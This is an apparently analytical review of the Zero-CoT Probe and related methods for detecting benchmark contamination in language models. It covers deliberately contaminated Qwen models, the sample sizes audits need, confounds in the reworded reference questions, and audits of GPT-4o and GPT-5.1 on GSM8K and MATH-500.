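| Zero-step accuracy | 45.8% | 42.0% | 33.4% |
| Reasoning gap | 50.0 | 52.6 | 62.8 |

The reasoning gap grows by 2.6 points when the words change and by another 10.2 when the numbers change too. We would expect this if the model had linked the answers mainly to the content of the questions.

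Lan and colleagues also tested intermediate stages, giving the model part of the reasoning and making it answer from there. The less reasoning they supplied, the more accuracy on contaminated questions exceeded accuracy on clean ones. This gradual change suggests that the gap in the zero-step test isn't just a reaction to an unfamiliar reply format.

However, much of the masking may be a ceiling effect, because the model already solves nearly every question. On harder benchmarks, memorisation can also raise accuracy with full reasoning, as it did in the models that Lan and colleagues contaminated on purpose. Removing the reasoning is therefore most useful when a model answers nearly every question correctly with it, because on harder benchmarks an auditor may find a gap with or without the reasoning.

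### Models contaminated on purpose

Outsiders have to trust developers' accounts of what existing models were trained on, and cannot know what else was in the data. Lan and colleagues therefore contaminated two models themselves. They trained Qwen2.5-Math on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, and Qwen3-8B on a mix of physics, chemistry, business and finance questions from the benchmarks MMLU-Pro and XFinBench.

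They split each collection into halves, with 2,172 questions per half for Omni-MATH and 1,325 for the mixed set. They used GPT-style paraphrasing to produce six reworded versions of every question in one half and trained the models only on those versions, leaving out the other half. They then tested each contaminated model on the original wording, so the experiment copies what a dishonest publisher would do.

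Training had two stages, the first of which taught the models to imitate worked solutions. The published settings imply that each question appeared about seven times at this stage, in varying words. The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries each question several times and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Many current reasoning models go through both stages.

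The second stage makes the trial more demanding, because reinforcement learning can hide contamination from other tests. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports how several detectors performed as a contaminated model received more reinforcement learning. One detector looks for answers that vary suspiciously little when the model repeats a question. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, its average score was already low at about 56 before reinforcement learning, and fell to 53 after 156 steps. Reinforcement learning encourages a model to try different lines of reasoning, so its answers vary more even when it has memorized the question. The Zero-CoT Probe doesn't depend on how much the answers vary.

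Lan and colleagues report these results for the two output-only scores:

| | Original | Reference | Contamination Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Omni-MATH, contaminated half** | | | |
| Accuracy | 26.1% | 17.5% | 1.000 |
| Consistency | 28.0% | 23.2% | 0.997 |
| **Omni-MATH, held-out half** | | | |
| Accuracy | 13.8% | 12.3% | 0.551 |
| Consistency | 17.1% | 15.9% | 0.636 |
| **Mixed subjects, contaminated half** | | | |
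| Accuracy | 24.8% | 15.4% | 1.000 |
| Consistency | 25.1% | 19.6% | 1.000 |
| **Mixed subjects, held-out half** | | | |
| Accuracy | 15.3% | 14.4% | 0.559 |
| Consistency | 17.2% | 16.4% | 0.521 |

This comparison is the best evidence for the probe. On Omni-MATH, the same model has a reference gap of 8.6 points on questions whose rewordings it had trained on and 1.5 on held-out questions. On the mixed-subject set, the gaps are 9.4 and 0.9. Any general difficulty with the reply format or with rewritten questions should have affected both halves, so we can subtract the held-out gap and attribute the remainder to contamination, about 7 points for Omni-MATH and 8 for the mixed-subject set. Contamination that included renumbered variants of the questions also produced high scores.

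With full reasoning, accuracy rose on the contaminated halves and stayed about the same on the held-out halves. Lan and colleagues conclude that the models had not become better at reasoning in general. That seems right, but the Omni-MATH model may have learned more than a list of answers. It had never seen any of the reference questions, yet it got 17.5% right from the contaminated half and 12.3% from the held-out half. With more than 2,000 questions in each half, a random split would very rarely produce a five-point difference.

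If the split was random, training on the rewordings also helped the model with renumbered questions, perhaps because it had learned how to approach those problems. The reference gap leaves out this part of the benefit, so the model's total advantage from contamination was probably larger than the gap. The same comparison on the mixed set gives a difference of only one point, so the effect may depend on the kind of question.

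The contamination in this trial was also fairly heavy. The models trained on six versions of every question, with full solutions, and then practised on the questions again. A benchmark that leaks by accident may appear only once or twice in an enormous amount of training data. The trial therefore shows that the probe can detect heavy, deliberate contamination, but it provides much less information about how well the probe would detect an ordinary leak.

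### How many questions the probe needs

A contaminated model does not always get a high score. Lan and colleagues took the model contaminated with Omni-MATH and ran the probe on samples of different sizes. The previous section gave some of the accuracy results. The full results also cover samples of 200 and 500 questions, and consistency:

| Questions | Accuracy: reference gap | Accuracy: confidence | Consistency: gap | Consistency: confidence |
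|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10.0 | 0.578 | 2.0 | 0.500 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.794 | 2.0 | 0.500 |
| 200 | 7.5 | 0.888 | 5.5 | 0.632 |
| 500 | 8.2 | 0.999 | 2.8 | 0.590 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 1.000 | 4.9 | 0.986 |

The score rises from 0.794 with 100 questions to 0.888 with 200, even though the gap shrinks from 10 points to 7.5. An auditor who ranked two models with these results by score would put the one with the smaller gap first.

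This happens because chance matters less in a larger sample. In the sample of 50, 13 pairs (26%) counted in McNemar's test. If that share stays about the same, the typical chance variation in the gap is √(0.26/50), or about 7 points, with 50 questions and √(0.26/1,000), or about 1.6 points, with 1,000. A gap of 10 points is therefore about 1.4 times the typical chance variation in the small sample and about 6 times in the large one.

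With 500 questions, a model that had trained on six rewordings of each one scored only 0.590 on consistency. The shared mistakes described in the previous section also occur on reference questions, which narrows the gap between those questions and the benchmark's. An audit of this size that relied on consistency alone, as it might if the benchmark's answers were secret, would probably have missed the contamination.

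### Whether the reference questions are harder without steps

All of these results depend on the reference questions being as hard as the originals. To show this, Lan and colleagues rely partly on the nearly equal scores in the full-reasoning run. But nearly equal scores close to the maximum do not show that the two sets are equally hard to answer without reasoning. Similarly, a person with a calculator could get nearly every sum right in two sets, even if one set is much harder to do mentally.

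The books question shows how this could happen. 12 × 80 ÷ 6 is easy to do mentally because 12 ÷ 6 is 2, and the reference version, 15 × 90 ÷ 5, is just as easy because 15 ÷ 5 is 3. But the rules for rewriting would also have allowed 15 × 70 ÷ 6. These numbers are about as large as the originals and the answer, 175, is a whole number, but 15 ÷ 6 is not, so dividing first no longer leaves an easy multiplication. This would make little difference to a model that writes out its work, but a model that has to answer at once might fail, and the failure would look like contamination.

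*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) made 5,000 new questions by changing the names and numbers in 100 questions from the GSM8K benchmark. Many models were less accurate on the new questions, and the paper concluded that language models lack genuine reasoning. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) repeated the comparison with 20 open-weight models and found a statistically significant change in only 8. It also found that the new questions contained larger numbers than the originals. After accounting for this, half of those 8 results were no longer significant.

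A non-significant result does not rule out a drop, particularly with only 100 original questions. But the models in this study wrote out their steps. If larger numbers make the questions harder even then, they could easily have a bigger effect when the model has to do the whole calculation at once.

*GSM-Symbolic* describes this explanation as unlikely because most of the final answers have fewer than five digits, a range it says models such as Gemma2-9B can handle accurately. But this does little to defend the Zero-CoT Probe, because a model that does each sum correctly when it writes them down one by one may not be able to do several in a row without writing anything.

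The probe is better protected against large numbers than GSM-Symbolic was, because its rules keep each new number close to the old one. An auditor can check this with a measure from Długosz and colleagues, who add up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in a question. The books question comes to 3.76, the notebooks question to 3.83, and the awkward version with 15, 70 and 6 to 3.80. An auditor can therefore use the measure to detect larger numbers, but not numbers that no longer divide evenly.

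Długosz and colleagues also found that results can depend on the prompt. For five of the eight models with a significant change, the change was not significant under any of four other prompt formats. Two of these formats only changed how the model laid out its written solution, so arithmetic can't fully explain the results. The probe forces open-weight models to answer in a single format, so an audit is worth repeating with two or three others to see whether the gap remains.

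The main reply to the objection is that the clean controls show no comparable gap. If rewriting made word problems much harder to solve without chain-of-thought reasoning, scores on GSM1K should have fallen as well. Both models started from lower scores there, which left less room for a drop but doesn't fully explain the result. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-Math lost 27% of its correct answers when the questions changed. The same proportional loss on GSM1K would have been about 6 points, but the model lost only 1.1. DeepSeek-Math would have lost about 4 points but instead gained 2.3. Chance could account for part of the difference, but probably not for all of it in both models.

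The held-out halves are stronger evidence because they come from the same benchmarks as the contaminated halves and have many more questions. Judging by them, the effect of rewriting is about one point on those benchmarks.

The reworded questions also provide some evidence of memorisation, and the objection doesn't apply to it. They keep the original numbers, so the arithmetic is identical, but Qwen2.5-Math still scored 6 points lower on reworded MATH questions than on the originals, and DeepSeek-Math scored 7 points lower. Unless the paraphrases are harder to follow, the exact wording must have helped the models. The drop is a cautious estimate of memorisation because it leaves out any memorised answers that the models still gave after the rewording. On GSM8K the drop was only 2 to 4 points, part of which could be chance.

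The controls still do not cover the largest reference gaps, which are on MATH, because MATH has no equivalent of GSM1K. The held-out half of Omni-MATH is the closest substitute, but the model got less than 14% of those questions right without steps. The ones it got right were probably the simplest, and changing the numbers in a very simple sum may make little difference. MATH, where Qwen2.5-Math got 53% right, could have many more questions that the model can only just answer without steps, thanks to convenient numbers. This may explain some of the 18-point gap, but the evidence from rewording makes it unlikely to explain all of it.

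On the held-out halves, which serve as controls, all four scores for both models are slightly higher on the original questions than on the reference questions. Each model's four scores come from the same questions, so this is much weaker evidence than eight independent results would be, but it is consistent with the reference questions being very slightly harder. An effect of about one point is small next to a gap of 8 or 18 points, but it could account for much or all of the one- or two-point gaps found in some audits of public test splits.

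An auditor who moves to a new benchmark also needs a new control, because rewriting may have a different effect there. One option is to see how other models do on the same two sets, as *ConStat* (2024), another contamination test, does with a group of reference models. If they all do worse on the new questions, the questions are probably harder. Lan and colleagues avoid reference models because it is so difficult to find one that is certainly clean. Even ConStat's own group includes two Llama models that *ConStat* reports as very likely to be contaminated on several benchmarks. A contaminated reference model also does worse on new questions, which makes those questions look harder than they are and the test more likely to miss contamination.

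Models older than the benchmark avoid this problem. Zhang and colleagues checked GSM1K with GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, chosen because both predate GSM8K's influence on training data, and found little difference between GSM1K and GSM8K. But models that old can solve few of these problems even with written steps, so they would be almost useless in a zero-step test. A benchmark published in 2026 is easier to check, because many capable models had finished training before it appeared. An auditor could test several of them on both sets of questions without reasoning, then subtract their average score gap from the suspect model's.

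## Qwen models on GSM8K and MATH-500: when the scores disagree

Lan and colleagues ran the probe on the training splits and also on GSM8K's 1,319 test questions and MATH-500, which has 500 questions from MATH's test split. For Qwen2.5-Math on MATH-500, the four scores disagree. Both token-probability scores give a Contamination Confidence above 0.998, while accuracy gives 0.520 and consistency 0.501, barely above the minimum.

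| | Zero-step accuracy, original | Zero-step accuracy, reference | Confidence: accuracy | Confidence: consistency | Confidence: first token | Confidence: all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, MATH-500 | 34.00% | 32.40% | 0.520 | 0.501 | > 0.998 | > 0.998 |
| Qwen3, MATH-500 | 29.40% | 26.00% | 0.715 | 0.514 | > 0.998 | > 0.998 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, GSM8K | 29.72% | 28.05% | 0.617 | 0.816 | 0.819 | 0.998 |
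| Qwen3, GSM8K | 27.75% | 27.14% | 0.501 | 0.590 | 0.543 | 0.565 |

A confidence of 0.520 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.23, so an uncontaminated model would show a gap at least this large in almost one audit in four. An auditor who could see only the model's output would have had no reason to suspect contamination.

Lan and colleagues say that the output-only scores "consistently corroborate" the token-probability results. They cite Qwen2.5-Math on GSM8K and Qwen3 on MATH-500 as examples but omit Qwen2.5-Math on MATH-500. Even in these two examples, only one of the two scores has a p-value below 0.05. For Qwen3 on MATH-500, the p-value is just under 0.05 for accuracy and about 0.25 for consistency. For Qwen2.5-Math on GSM8K, it is about 0.10 for accuracy and 0.02 for consistency.

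The output-only scores also rank the models in the wrong order. Lan and colleagues conclude that GSM8K's test split is probably clean for Qwen3, but Qwen3's consistency score on it (0.590) is higher than either output-only score for Qwen2.5-Math on MATH-500.

They also say that Qwen2.5-Math shows severe memorisation on both benchmarks. The evidence for GSM8K is much weaker than that, as we can see by comparing its gaps with those on GSM1K, the set of questions that the model cannot have trained on:

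| Qwen2.5-Math, original minus reference (percentage points) | GSM1K (clean) | GSM8K test split | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1.16 | 1.67 | 1.60 |
| Consistency | 0.66 | 2.35 | 1.00 |
| First-token probability | 2.3 | 1.9 | 8.7 |
| All-token probability | 1.8 | 3.3 | 7.4 |

GSM8K's test split looks much like GSM1K, the clean set, and its first-token gap is even smaller. Its all-token confidence is high partly because it has more questions. MATH-500's token-probability gaps are about four times those on GSM1K, but its accuracy gap is hardly larger.

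### Completing half a question

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides independent evidence that Qwen models trained on MATH-500. The paper investigates why Qwen2.5 models improved on MATH-500 after reinforcement learning even when the rewards were random, while Llama models did not. One possible explanation was that the Qwen models had already memorized the answers and the training only made them easier to recall.

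To check for contamination, Wu and colleagues cut off each question after 40%, 60% or 80% of its text and let the model continue. They recorded how often it reproduced the missing text exactly and how often its continuation contained the right answer. One MATH-500 question asks for how many integers *n* greater than 1 the number 2²⁴ is a perfect *n*th power. Given only the words up to "is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the question and solved it correctly, getting 7. Llama 3.1 8B produced a different question about divisors.

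This table shows how often each model reproduced the rest of a question exactly when given the first 60%. AIME is an annual American mathematics competition, and each year's set here has 30 questions. The LiveMathBench version dates from May 2025, after the release of Qwen2.5.

| | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveMathBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6% | 20.0% | 0% | 0% |
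| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 13.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 32.0% | 23.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The two years of AIME make the fairest comparison because the questions come from the same competition and share a style. Wu and colleagues gave the models the first 80% of each question. Qwen2.5-Math completed 17 of the 30 questions from 2024 but only 5 of the 30 from 2025, while Llama completed 4 from 2024 and 3 from 2025. Qwen's 17 completions are too many to be explained by some questions having predictable endings.

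Qwen2.5-Math's answers show a similar pattern. It solved 72.2% of MATH-500 when given the full questions, 53.6% when given the first 60% of each question, and 41.2% when given the first 40%. On AIME 2024, it got 4 questions right with either the full text or 40% of it. On AIME 2025, it got 5 right with the full text and none with 40%.

Some of the accuracy comparisons are less informative because the models scored poorly even with the full questions. Llama 3.1 8B answered 2.4% of MATH-500 correctly from 60% of the text, but only 1.6% from the full questions. Qwen2.5-Math fell to 2% on LiveMathBench, but it solved only 7% when given the full questions. The completion rates are better evidence, since a model can recite a question that it cannot solve.

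These results are also for base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. In their main trials, Lan and colleagues used the instruction-trained version of Qwen2.5-Math. It solved 83.6% of MATH-500 when given the full questions and 31.8% when given only the first 60% of each, so it kept 38% of its accuracy. The instruction-trained Llama 3.1 8B went from 43.6% to 15.0% and kept 34%, almost the same share. In the Qwen3 family, the base 8B model completed 32.0% of MATH-500 questions exactly, but the version with later training completed only 5.8%.

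The later training cannot remove the test questions from the model's history, so both versions are contaminated. But it makes the model much less likely to recite them, so a recitation test on the finished model can easily miss contamination in the base model. The prompt format also matters, since putting the partial question into the usual chat format cut the base Qwen2.5-Math's accuracy from 53.6% to 20.2%.

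Unlike the Zero-CoT Probe, the test by Wu and colleagues let models write at any length, so a model could recite the question and then solve it step by step. A model might have memorized much of the wording of MATH-500 but few direct links from its questions to their answers.

### Adding another question from the benchmark

A third method, Contamination Detection via Context (CoDeC), looks at the probability of the benchmark's text. It was introduced by Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*. The auditor measures how likely the model finds a question, then puts another randomly chosen item from the same benchmark in front of it and measures again. For a question *x*, the change is

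Δ(*x*) = average log-probability of *x* after another item − average log-probability of *x* alone

The CoDeC score is the percentage of questions for which Δ is negative, meaning that the extra item made the text less likely. With an unfamiliar benchmark, the extra item usually helps because it shows the model the style and format. A model that trained on the benchmark has already learned these, so the item adds little and can disrupt its recall of the exact text.

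Zawalski and colleagues tested CoDeC on models with public training data. It ranked datasets the models had seen above unseen ones almost perfectly, with a score of 99.9%, where 50% is chance. Three older methods scored between 76% and 90%. Almost all datasets used in training had CoDeC scores above 80%, and almost all unseen ones were below 60%. The researchers call scores in between ambiguous and recommend comparing several models on the same benchmark. This caution is justified because Llama 3.1 8B scored 62% on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's release.

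These are some of their results:

| CoDeC score | GSM8K training split | GSM8K test split | MATH-500 questions | MATH-500 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68% | 20% | 70% | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B | 21% | 14% | – | 5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54% | 28% | 14% | 6% |
| Pythia-12B | 5% | 6% | 5% | 14% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1% | 0% | 4% | 12% |

The Pythia models are useful for comparison because their training data predates both benchmarks. Qwen2.5-7B stands out on MATH-500's questions but not on the solutions. This fits a model that is more familiar with the questions than with the official solutions, and that familiarity might help little when the model has to answer without steps. However, Qwen2.5-7B may also have trained on solutions written differently from the official ones, which CoDeC could miss.

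On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B scores much higher on the training split than on the test split. Zawalski and colleagues point out that Qwen's developers trained on the training split and removed questions that overlapped heavily with the test split. This supports the view that the test split is mostly clean for Qwen2.5.

The probe's result for Qwen3 on GSM8K is clean, but another audit seems to contradict it. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (Senatorov, Vafin et al., 2026) reports CoDeC scores on GSM8K of 28.2% for Qwen3-4B and 1.3% for Pythia-1.4B. On MATH, the scores are 45.9% and 14.9%. The paper concludes that both benchmarks were partly in Qwen3's training data.

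But the two audits used different questions. Senatorov and colleagues started with 7,043 GSM8K problems and made their own training and test sets from them. The public test split has only 1,319 questions, so at least four fifths of their problems must come from the public training split. A model could have trained on those training problems without ever seeing the public test questions.

Qwen3-4B is also about three times the size of Pythia-1.4B, and Zawalski and colleagues advise using a reference model of similar size and design. Pythia-12B scores 5% or 6% on GSM8K, so some of the difference may have nothing to do with contamination. Lan and colleagues used Qwen3-8B in their other trials, and its CoDeC score on the public test split is 14%, lower than the 19% for Llama 3.1 8B. CoDeC also measures familiarity with a benchmark's text, and similar text elsewhere in the training data can raise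 the score. The probe measures whether the model has an advantage in giving the answers, so a CoDeC score of 28.2% and the absence of a gap on the probe can both be right.

Senatorov and colleagues also argue for memorisation on other grounds. They gave the four arithmetic operators new meanings in each GSM8K problem without changing the story or numbers. Every model's CoDeC score fell to zero, which they attribute to the loss of the memorised text. But they also added the new definitions to every prompt. This repeated text could produce the zero by itself, because one item then helps the model predict the next. Zawalski and colleagues found that even adding labels lowers the scores of datasets a model has trained on.

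After further training on the altered problems, Qwen3-4B still gave the original answer 42.0% of the time and the new answer 0.2% of the time. Senatorov and colleagues interpret this as recall, but a model would also give the original answers if it ignored the new definitions and did ordinary arithmetic.

### How many questions the audit needed

The evidence for contamination is much stronger on MATH-500 than on GSM8K's test split, but zero-step accuracy barely reflects this, partly because 500 questions are too few to detect a small gap.

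Lan and colleagues do not print the paired results, but only one set of counts fits both the accuracy figures and the confidence of 0.520:

| Qwen2.5-Math on MATH-500 | Reference right | Reference wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original right** | 120 | 50 | 170 |
| **Original wrong** | 42 | 288 | 330 |
| **Total** | 162 | 338 | 500 |

The 92 pairs that count in McNemar's test split 50 to 42, which could easily happen by chance.

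To work out how many questions would be enough, let *d* be the share of pairs with only one right answer, *n* the number of pairs and Δ the true gap in accuracy. When the gap is small, the typical chance variation in the measured gap is about √(*d*/*n*). A one-sided test at the 5% level needs a measured gap of at least 1.645 times this amount. To reach that in 80% of audits, the true gap has to be larger by another 0.84 times the same amount. Setting Δ equal to (1.645 + 0.84)√(*d*/*n*) and solving for *n* gives

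*n* ≈ (1.645 + 0.84)² · *d*/Δ²

Suppose *d* is 0.2, close to the 0.184 in the table. For a gap of 1.6 points, *n* is 6.175 × 0.2 ÷ 0.016², or about 4,800 questions. The same calculation for other gaps gives:

| True gap in accuracy | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 12,400 |
| 1.6 points | 4,800 |
| 3.4 points | 1,070 |
| 5 points | 490 |
| 8.7 points | 160 |

If the true gap were 1.6 points, an audit with 500 questions would detect it only about one time in five. Lan and colleagues suggest 200 to 500 questions for accuracy, but they based that range on a model with a gap of 8 to 10 points. MATH's full test split has 5,000 questions, so a large enough audit is possible, though it would no longer test MATH-500 alone.

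The figure of 4,800 holds only if the measured gap is the true one. With 92 pairs counting toward the result, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 5 points, so the audit is consistent with no gap or a moderate one. It rules out a gap close to the 18-point one on MATH's training split.

### Why the probabilities moved more than the answers

Sample size is only part of the explanation. The first-token probability gap on MATH-500 is 8.7 points. An accuracy gap that large would have shown up clearly with 500 questions, so the true accuracy gap seems to be smaller.

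Partial memorisation would explain this, since accuracy can miss it. On the reference set, Qwen2.5-Math gets 32.4% right and gives the correct answer's tokens an average probability of 25.6%. On the originals it gets 34.0% right, but the average probability is 33.0%. Some of that increase may be on questions it would have got right anyway, and some on questions where a wrong answer is still more likely, so accuracy barely changes.

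The new answers might also be harder for any model to predict. Many MATH answers are fractions or expressions, and changing the numbers could turn a common answer like 1/2 into a rare one like 7/12. The first-token gap is almost identical for Qwen2.5-Math and Qwen3, at 8.7 and 8.8 points, as we would expect if the questions caused it. But the two models come from the same developer and may have trained on much of the same data, which could also explain the similar gaps.

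The token-probability scores gave a confidence of only about 0.6 on the held-out half of Omni-MATH, even with more than 2,000 olympiad questions, which suggests that rewriting isn't the main cause. An auditor could check MATH-500 directly by running these scores on a Pythia model, which cannot have trained on it. Pythia would get few answers right, but that matters less for these scores than for accuracy.

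An auditor who sees only text can recover some of the missing information by asking for each zero-step answer many times with random sampling on. If contamination has raised the probability of a right answer from 5% to 30%, that answer should appear about 6 times in 20 instead of once. Zawalski and colleagues suggest estimating probabilities this way to use CoDeC on models that return only text, and warn that the estimates are noisier. Repeated sampling also takes many more queries and works only if the service allows the answers to vary.

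## GPT-4o and GPT-5.1: auditing models that can only be prompted

Lan and colleagues also audited two commercial OpenAI models, GPT-4o from 2024 and GPT-5.1 from November 2025. They instructed the models to answer directly and scored only accuracy and consistency. They used the same questions as for the Qwen models, the GSM8K test split and MATH-500. The p-values in this table are derived from the reported confidence scores.

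| | Original | Reference | Gap | Confidence | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o, GSM8K** | | | | | |
| Accuracy | 55.65% | 52.99% | 2.7 | 0.855 | 0.015 |
| Consistency | 55.42% | 52.99% | 2.4 | 0.790 | 0.027 |
| **GPT-4o, MATH-500** | | | | | |
| Accuracy | 38.00% | 32.93% | 5.1 | 0.984 | 0.0008 |
| Consistency | 39.80% | 32.93% | 6.9 | 0.989 | 0.0005 |
| **GPT-5.1, GSM8K** | | | | | |
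| Accuracy | 54.89% | 53.68% | 1.2 | 0.550 | 0.17 |
| Consistency | 53.22% | 52.39% | 0.8 | 0.509 | 0.27 |
| **GPT-5.1, MATH-500** | | | | | |
| Accuracy | 39.60% | 37.60% | 2.0 | 0.549 | 0.17 |
| Consistency | 44.40% | 42.60% | 1.8 | 0.521 | 0.23 |

The May version of the paper says that GPT-4o shows "definitive contamination" on both benchmarks, with scores above 0.85, but one of the four scores, 0.790 for consistency on GSM8K, is below that. The evidence of contamination is fairly strong for MATH-500, but for GSM8K it is much weaker than "definitive" suggests.

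### What a confidence of 0.855 means

To recover the p-value from a Contamination Confidence *C*, we first calculate *b* = 1/*C* − 1, which is 0.170 when *C* is 0.855. We then solve −*e* · *p* · ln *p* = 0.170 by trial and error, since there is no simple formula for *p*. Trying 0.01 gives 0.125, 0.02 gives 0.213, and 0.015 gives 0.171, so *p* is about 0.015.

GPT-4o got only the original question right in 140 pairs and only the reference question right in 105. In the other 1,074 pairs, it got both right or both wrong. If the two sets are equally hard, an uncontaminated model would produce a split at least this uneven in about one audit in 67.

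That would be good evidence from a single audit, but Lan and colleagues ran eight, testing four models on two benchmarks, and reported 24 scores. If every model were clean and the audits were independent, the chance of at least one p-value of 0.015 or lower would be 1 − 0.985⁸, or 11%. For 24 independent scores it would be 30%.

A simple correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. Converting the corrected p-values back to Contamination Confidence gives:

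| GPT-4o, accuracy | As reported | Corrected for 8 audits | Corrected for 24 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.855 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| MATH-500 | 0.984 | 0.92 | 0.82 |

The correction for 24 scores is too strict, because the scores within an audit come from the same answers and tend to rise and fall together. Even the less strict correction leaves little evidence for GSM8K, while the MATH-500 result holds up well.

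The correction also treats the two benchmarks as unrelated, which they probably aren't. Both are old and widely copied, so a developer whose training data includes one probably collected the other too. If we believe that GPT-4o memorised some of MATH-500, we should start with better than even odds that it memorised some of GSM8K. Someone who already suspected that this model had been trained on this benchmark would also have less reason to correct for the other audits.

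### Whether the questions explain GPT-4o's gap

A p-value only accounts for chance, so a gap can be statistically significant just because the reference set is slightly too hard. On the clean controls described earlier, rewriting the questions lowered the models' scores by about one point. Subtracting one point from GPT-4o's GSM8K gap leaves 1.7 points, with a p-value of about 0.08 before any correction for multiple tests.

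Lan and colleagues did not run either GPT model on a clean benchmark such as GSM1K, but the other models provide a rough comparison. On MATH-500, all four models did better on the original questions than on the reference set: Qwen2.5-Math by 1.6 points, GPT-5.1 by 2.0, Qwen3 by 3.4 and GPT-4o by 5.1. Part of GPT-4o's gap may therefore exist because the reference questions are harder to answer without steps. If that accounts for two points, about three remain unexplained. Chance variation is typically about 1.5 points, so a gap of three would make contamination likely but far from certain. Two points may also be too much to subtract, because the Qwen models have probably memorised some of the original questions too.

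GPT-4o's reference score of 32.93% does not match any whole number of correct answers out of 500. It matches 164 out of 498, so two replies may be missing, but Lan and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. Two missing replies could change the gap by only a fraction of a percentage point.

### Checking that the models answered at once

A model asked for an immediate answer may still reason first, either in the visible reply or hidden from the tester. The October revision reports three checks for this. Between 92.8% and 100% of replies gave the answer directly, depending on the model and question set. Lan and colleagues also measured the length of the replies, since a reply with written steps is much longer than a boxed number. Finally, they recorded the number of reasoning tokens OpenAI reported for each request, which was zero.

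Anyone with access to the models can repeat the first two checks, but the third depends on OpenAI. Reasoning models write their hidden steps in tokens that the caller can't see in the response, according to documentation from the software company Vstorm. The caller receives a count of these tokens but has no text to check it against.

The zero is plausible for GPT-5.1. Developers use a setting called reasoning effort to control how much a reasoning model thinks. According to Microsoft's developer documentation page *ReasoningEffort type*, GPT-5.1 defaults to "none", which turns reasoning off, and earlier models do not support that value. Lan and colleagues don't give the setting they used, but the default would have produced no hidden reasoning.

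The scores are better evidence because they don't depend on OpenAI's count. Qwen2.5-Math, a small model from 2024, gets about 96% of GSM8K's training questions right when it writes out its steps. GPT-5.1 got only 55% of the test questions right in this audit. Its score should have been far higher if it had used hidden reasoning on most of them, though it could still have done so on a few.

An auditor could look for hidden reasoning by timing the replies. A boxed number takes about the same time to write whatever the question, so consistently slower replies to hard questions would suggest hidden reasoning. Network delays and busy servers make single timings unreliable, so the auditor would need to repeat each request. The auditor could also include calculations with so many dependent steps that no current model can do them without intermediate reasoning. A model that gets those right must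 be reasoning before it gives the visible answer.

Hidden reasoning would mostly make the test miss contamination, because it closes the reference gap just as written reasoning does. It could therefore explain GPT-5.1's low score but is unlikely to explain GPT-4o's high score.

### Replies that break the instruction

At the lowest rate of direct answers, 7.2% of replies did not answer immediately. That would be 36 replies on MATH-500, where GPT-4o's gap is about 25 questions. Lan and colleagues do not say how they scored these replies, which can matter a great deal.

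Suppose a clean model would get 38% of both sets right if it always answered at once. It follows the instruction on all 500 originals but writes out its steps on 35 of the 500 reference questions, and gets all 35 right. The auditor could treat those replies in several ways:

| Treatment of the 35 replies | Original | Reference | Reference gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark the final answer as usual | 38.0% | 42.3% | −4.3 |
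| Count them as wrong | 38.0% | 35.3% | 2.7 |
| Drop those pairs | 38.0% | 38.0% | 0 |

The same replies give a gap of either −4.3 or 2.7 points, a seven-point difference unrelated to memory. This is close to the worst case, because all the replies that broke the instruction are in one set. If the model broke it equally often on both sets, most of the difference would cancel out.

Dropping the pairs can hide contamination, even though it looks like the safest choice in this example. A model that remembers an answer can give it without writing out steps, but it may be more likely to write them out on the new version, where it remembers nothing. Pairs with a recalled original and a worked-out reference answer are the most useful for the audit, and this rule would remove them. Counting the reasoned replies as wrong keeps those pairs, but it could flag a clean model that writes out its steps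 because the new numbers are awkward.

An auditor should therefore report the rate of direct answers separately for the originals and the reference set, and calculate the gap under all three rules. If the gap stays about the same, the replies that didn't follow the instruction don't materially affect the result. The auditor can also resend the request until the model answers directly, but this gives the model extra attempts on some questions, so both sets need the same limit on retries.

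### Why GPT-5.1 scored low

In the May version of their paper, Lan and colleagues suggested, based on GPT-5.1's scores, that its developers had "likely implemented aggressive data decontamination or filtering". The October revision draws no conclusion about the model's training data. The later position is better supported, because no score on the Zero-CoT Probe indicates that a model is uncontaminated.

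GPT-5.1's training data may really have contained fewer copies of these questions. OpenAI could have filtered them out or collected a different mix of text. A filter would probably have missed many rewordings, but it could still have reduced how often the model trained on each question, and so how many answers it memorized.

GPT-5.1 might also have trained on the questions without being able to recall the answers under this prompt. Later training can suppress recall, as it did for Qwen3-8B in the tests by Wu and colleagues. OpenAI trained GPT-5.1 to reason, and such a model may be bad at recalling a stored answer when it has to reply immediately. Zero-step accuracy also depends on the prompt, and even repeating the question can change it, so a different prompt might have revealed a larger gap.

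Another possibility is that OpenAI trained GPT-5.1 on many renumbered versions of the questions, which would have made the reference set familiar too.

The simplest explanation is chance. GPT-5.1 did do slightly better on the originals, and its 95% confidence intervals leave room for a larger advantage:

| | GPT-4o's gap | GPT-5.1's gap | 95% interval for GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 2.7 | 1.2 | −1.1 to 3.5 |
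| MATH-500 | 5.1 | 2.0 | −1.7 to 5.7 |

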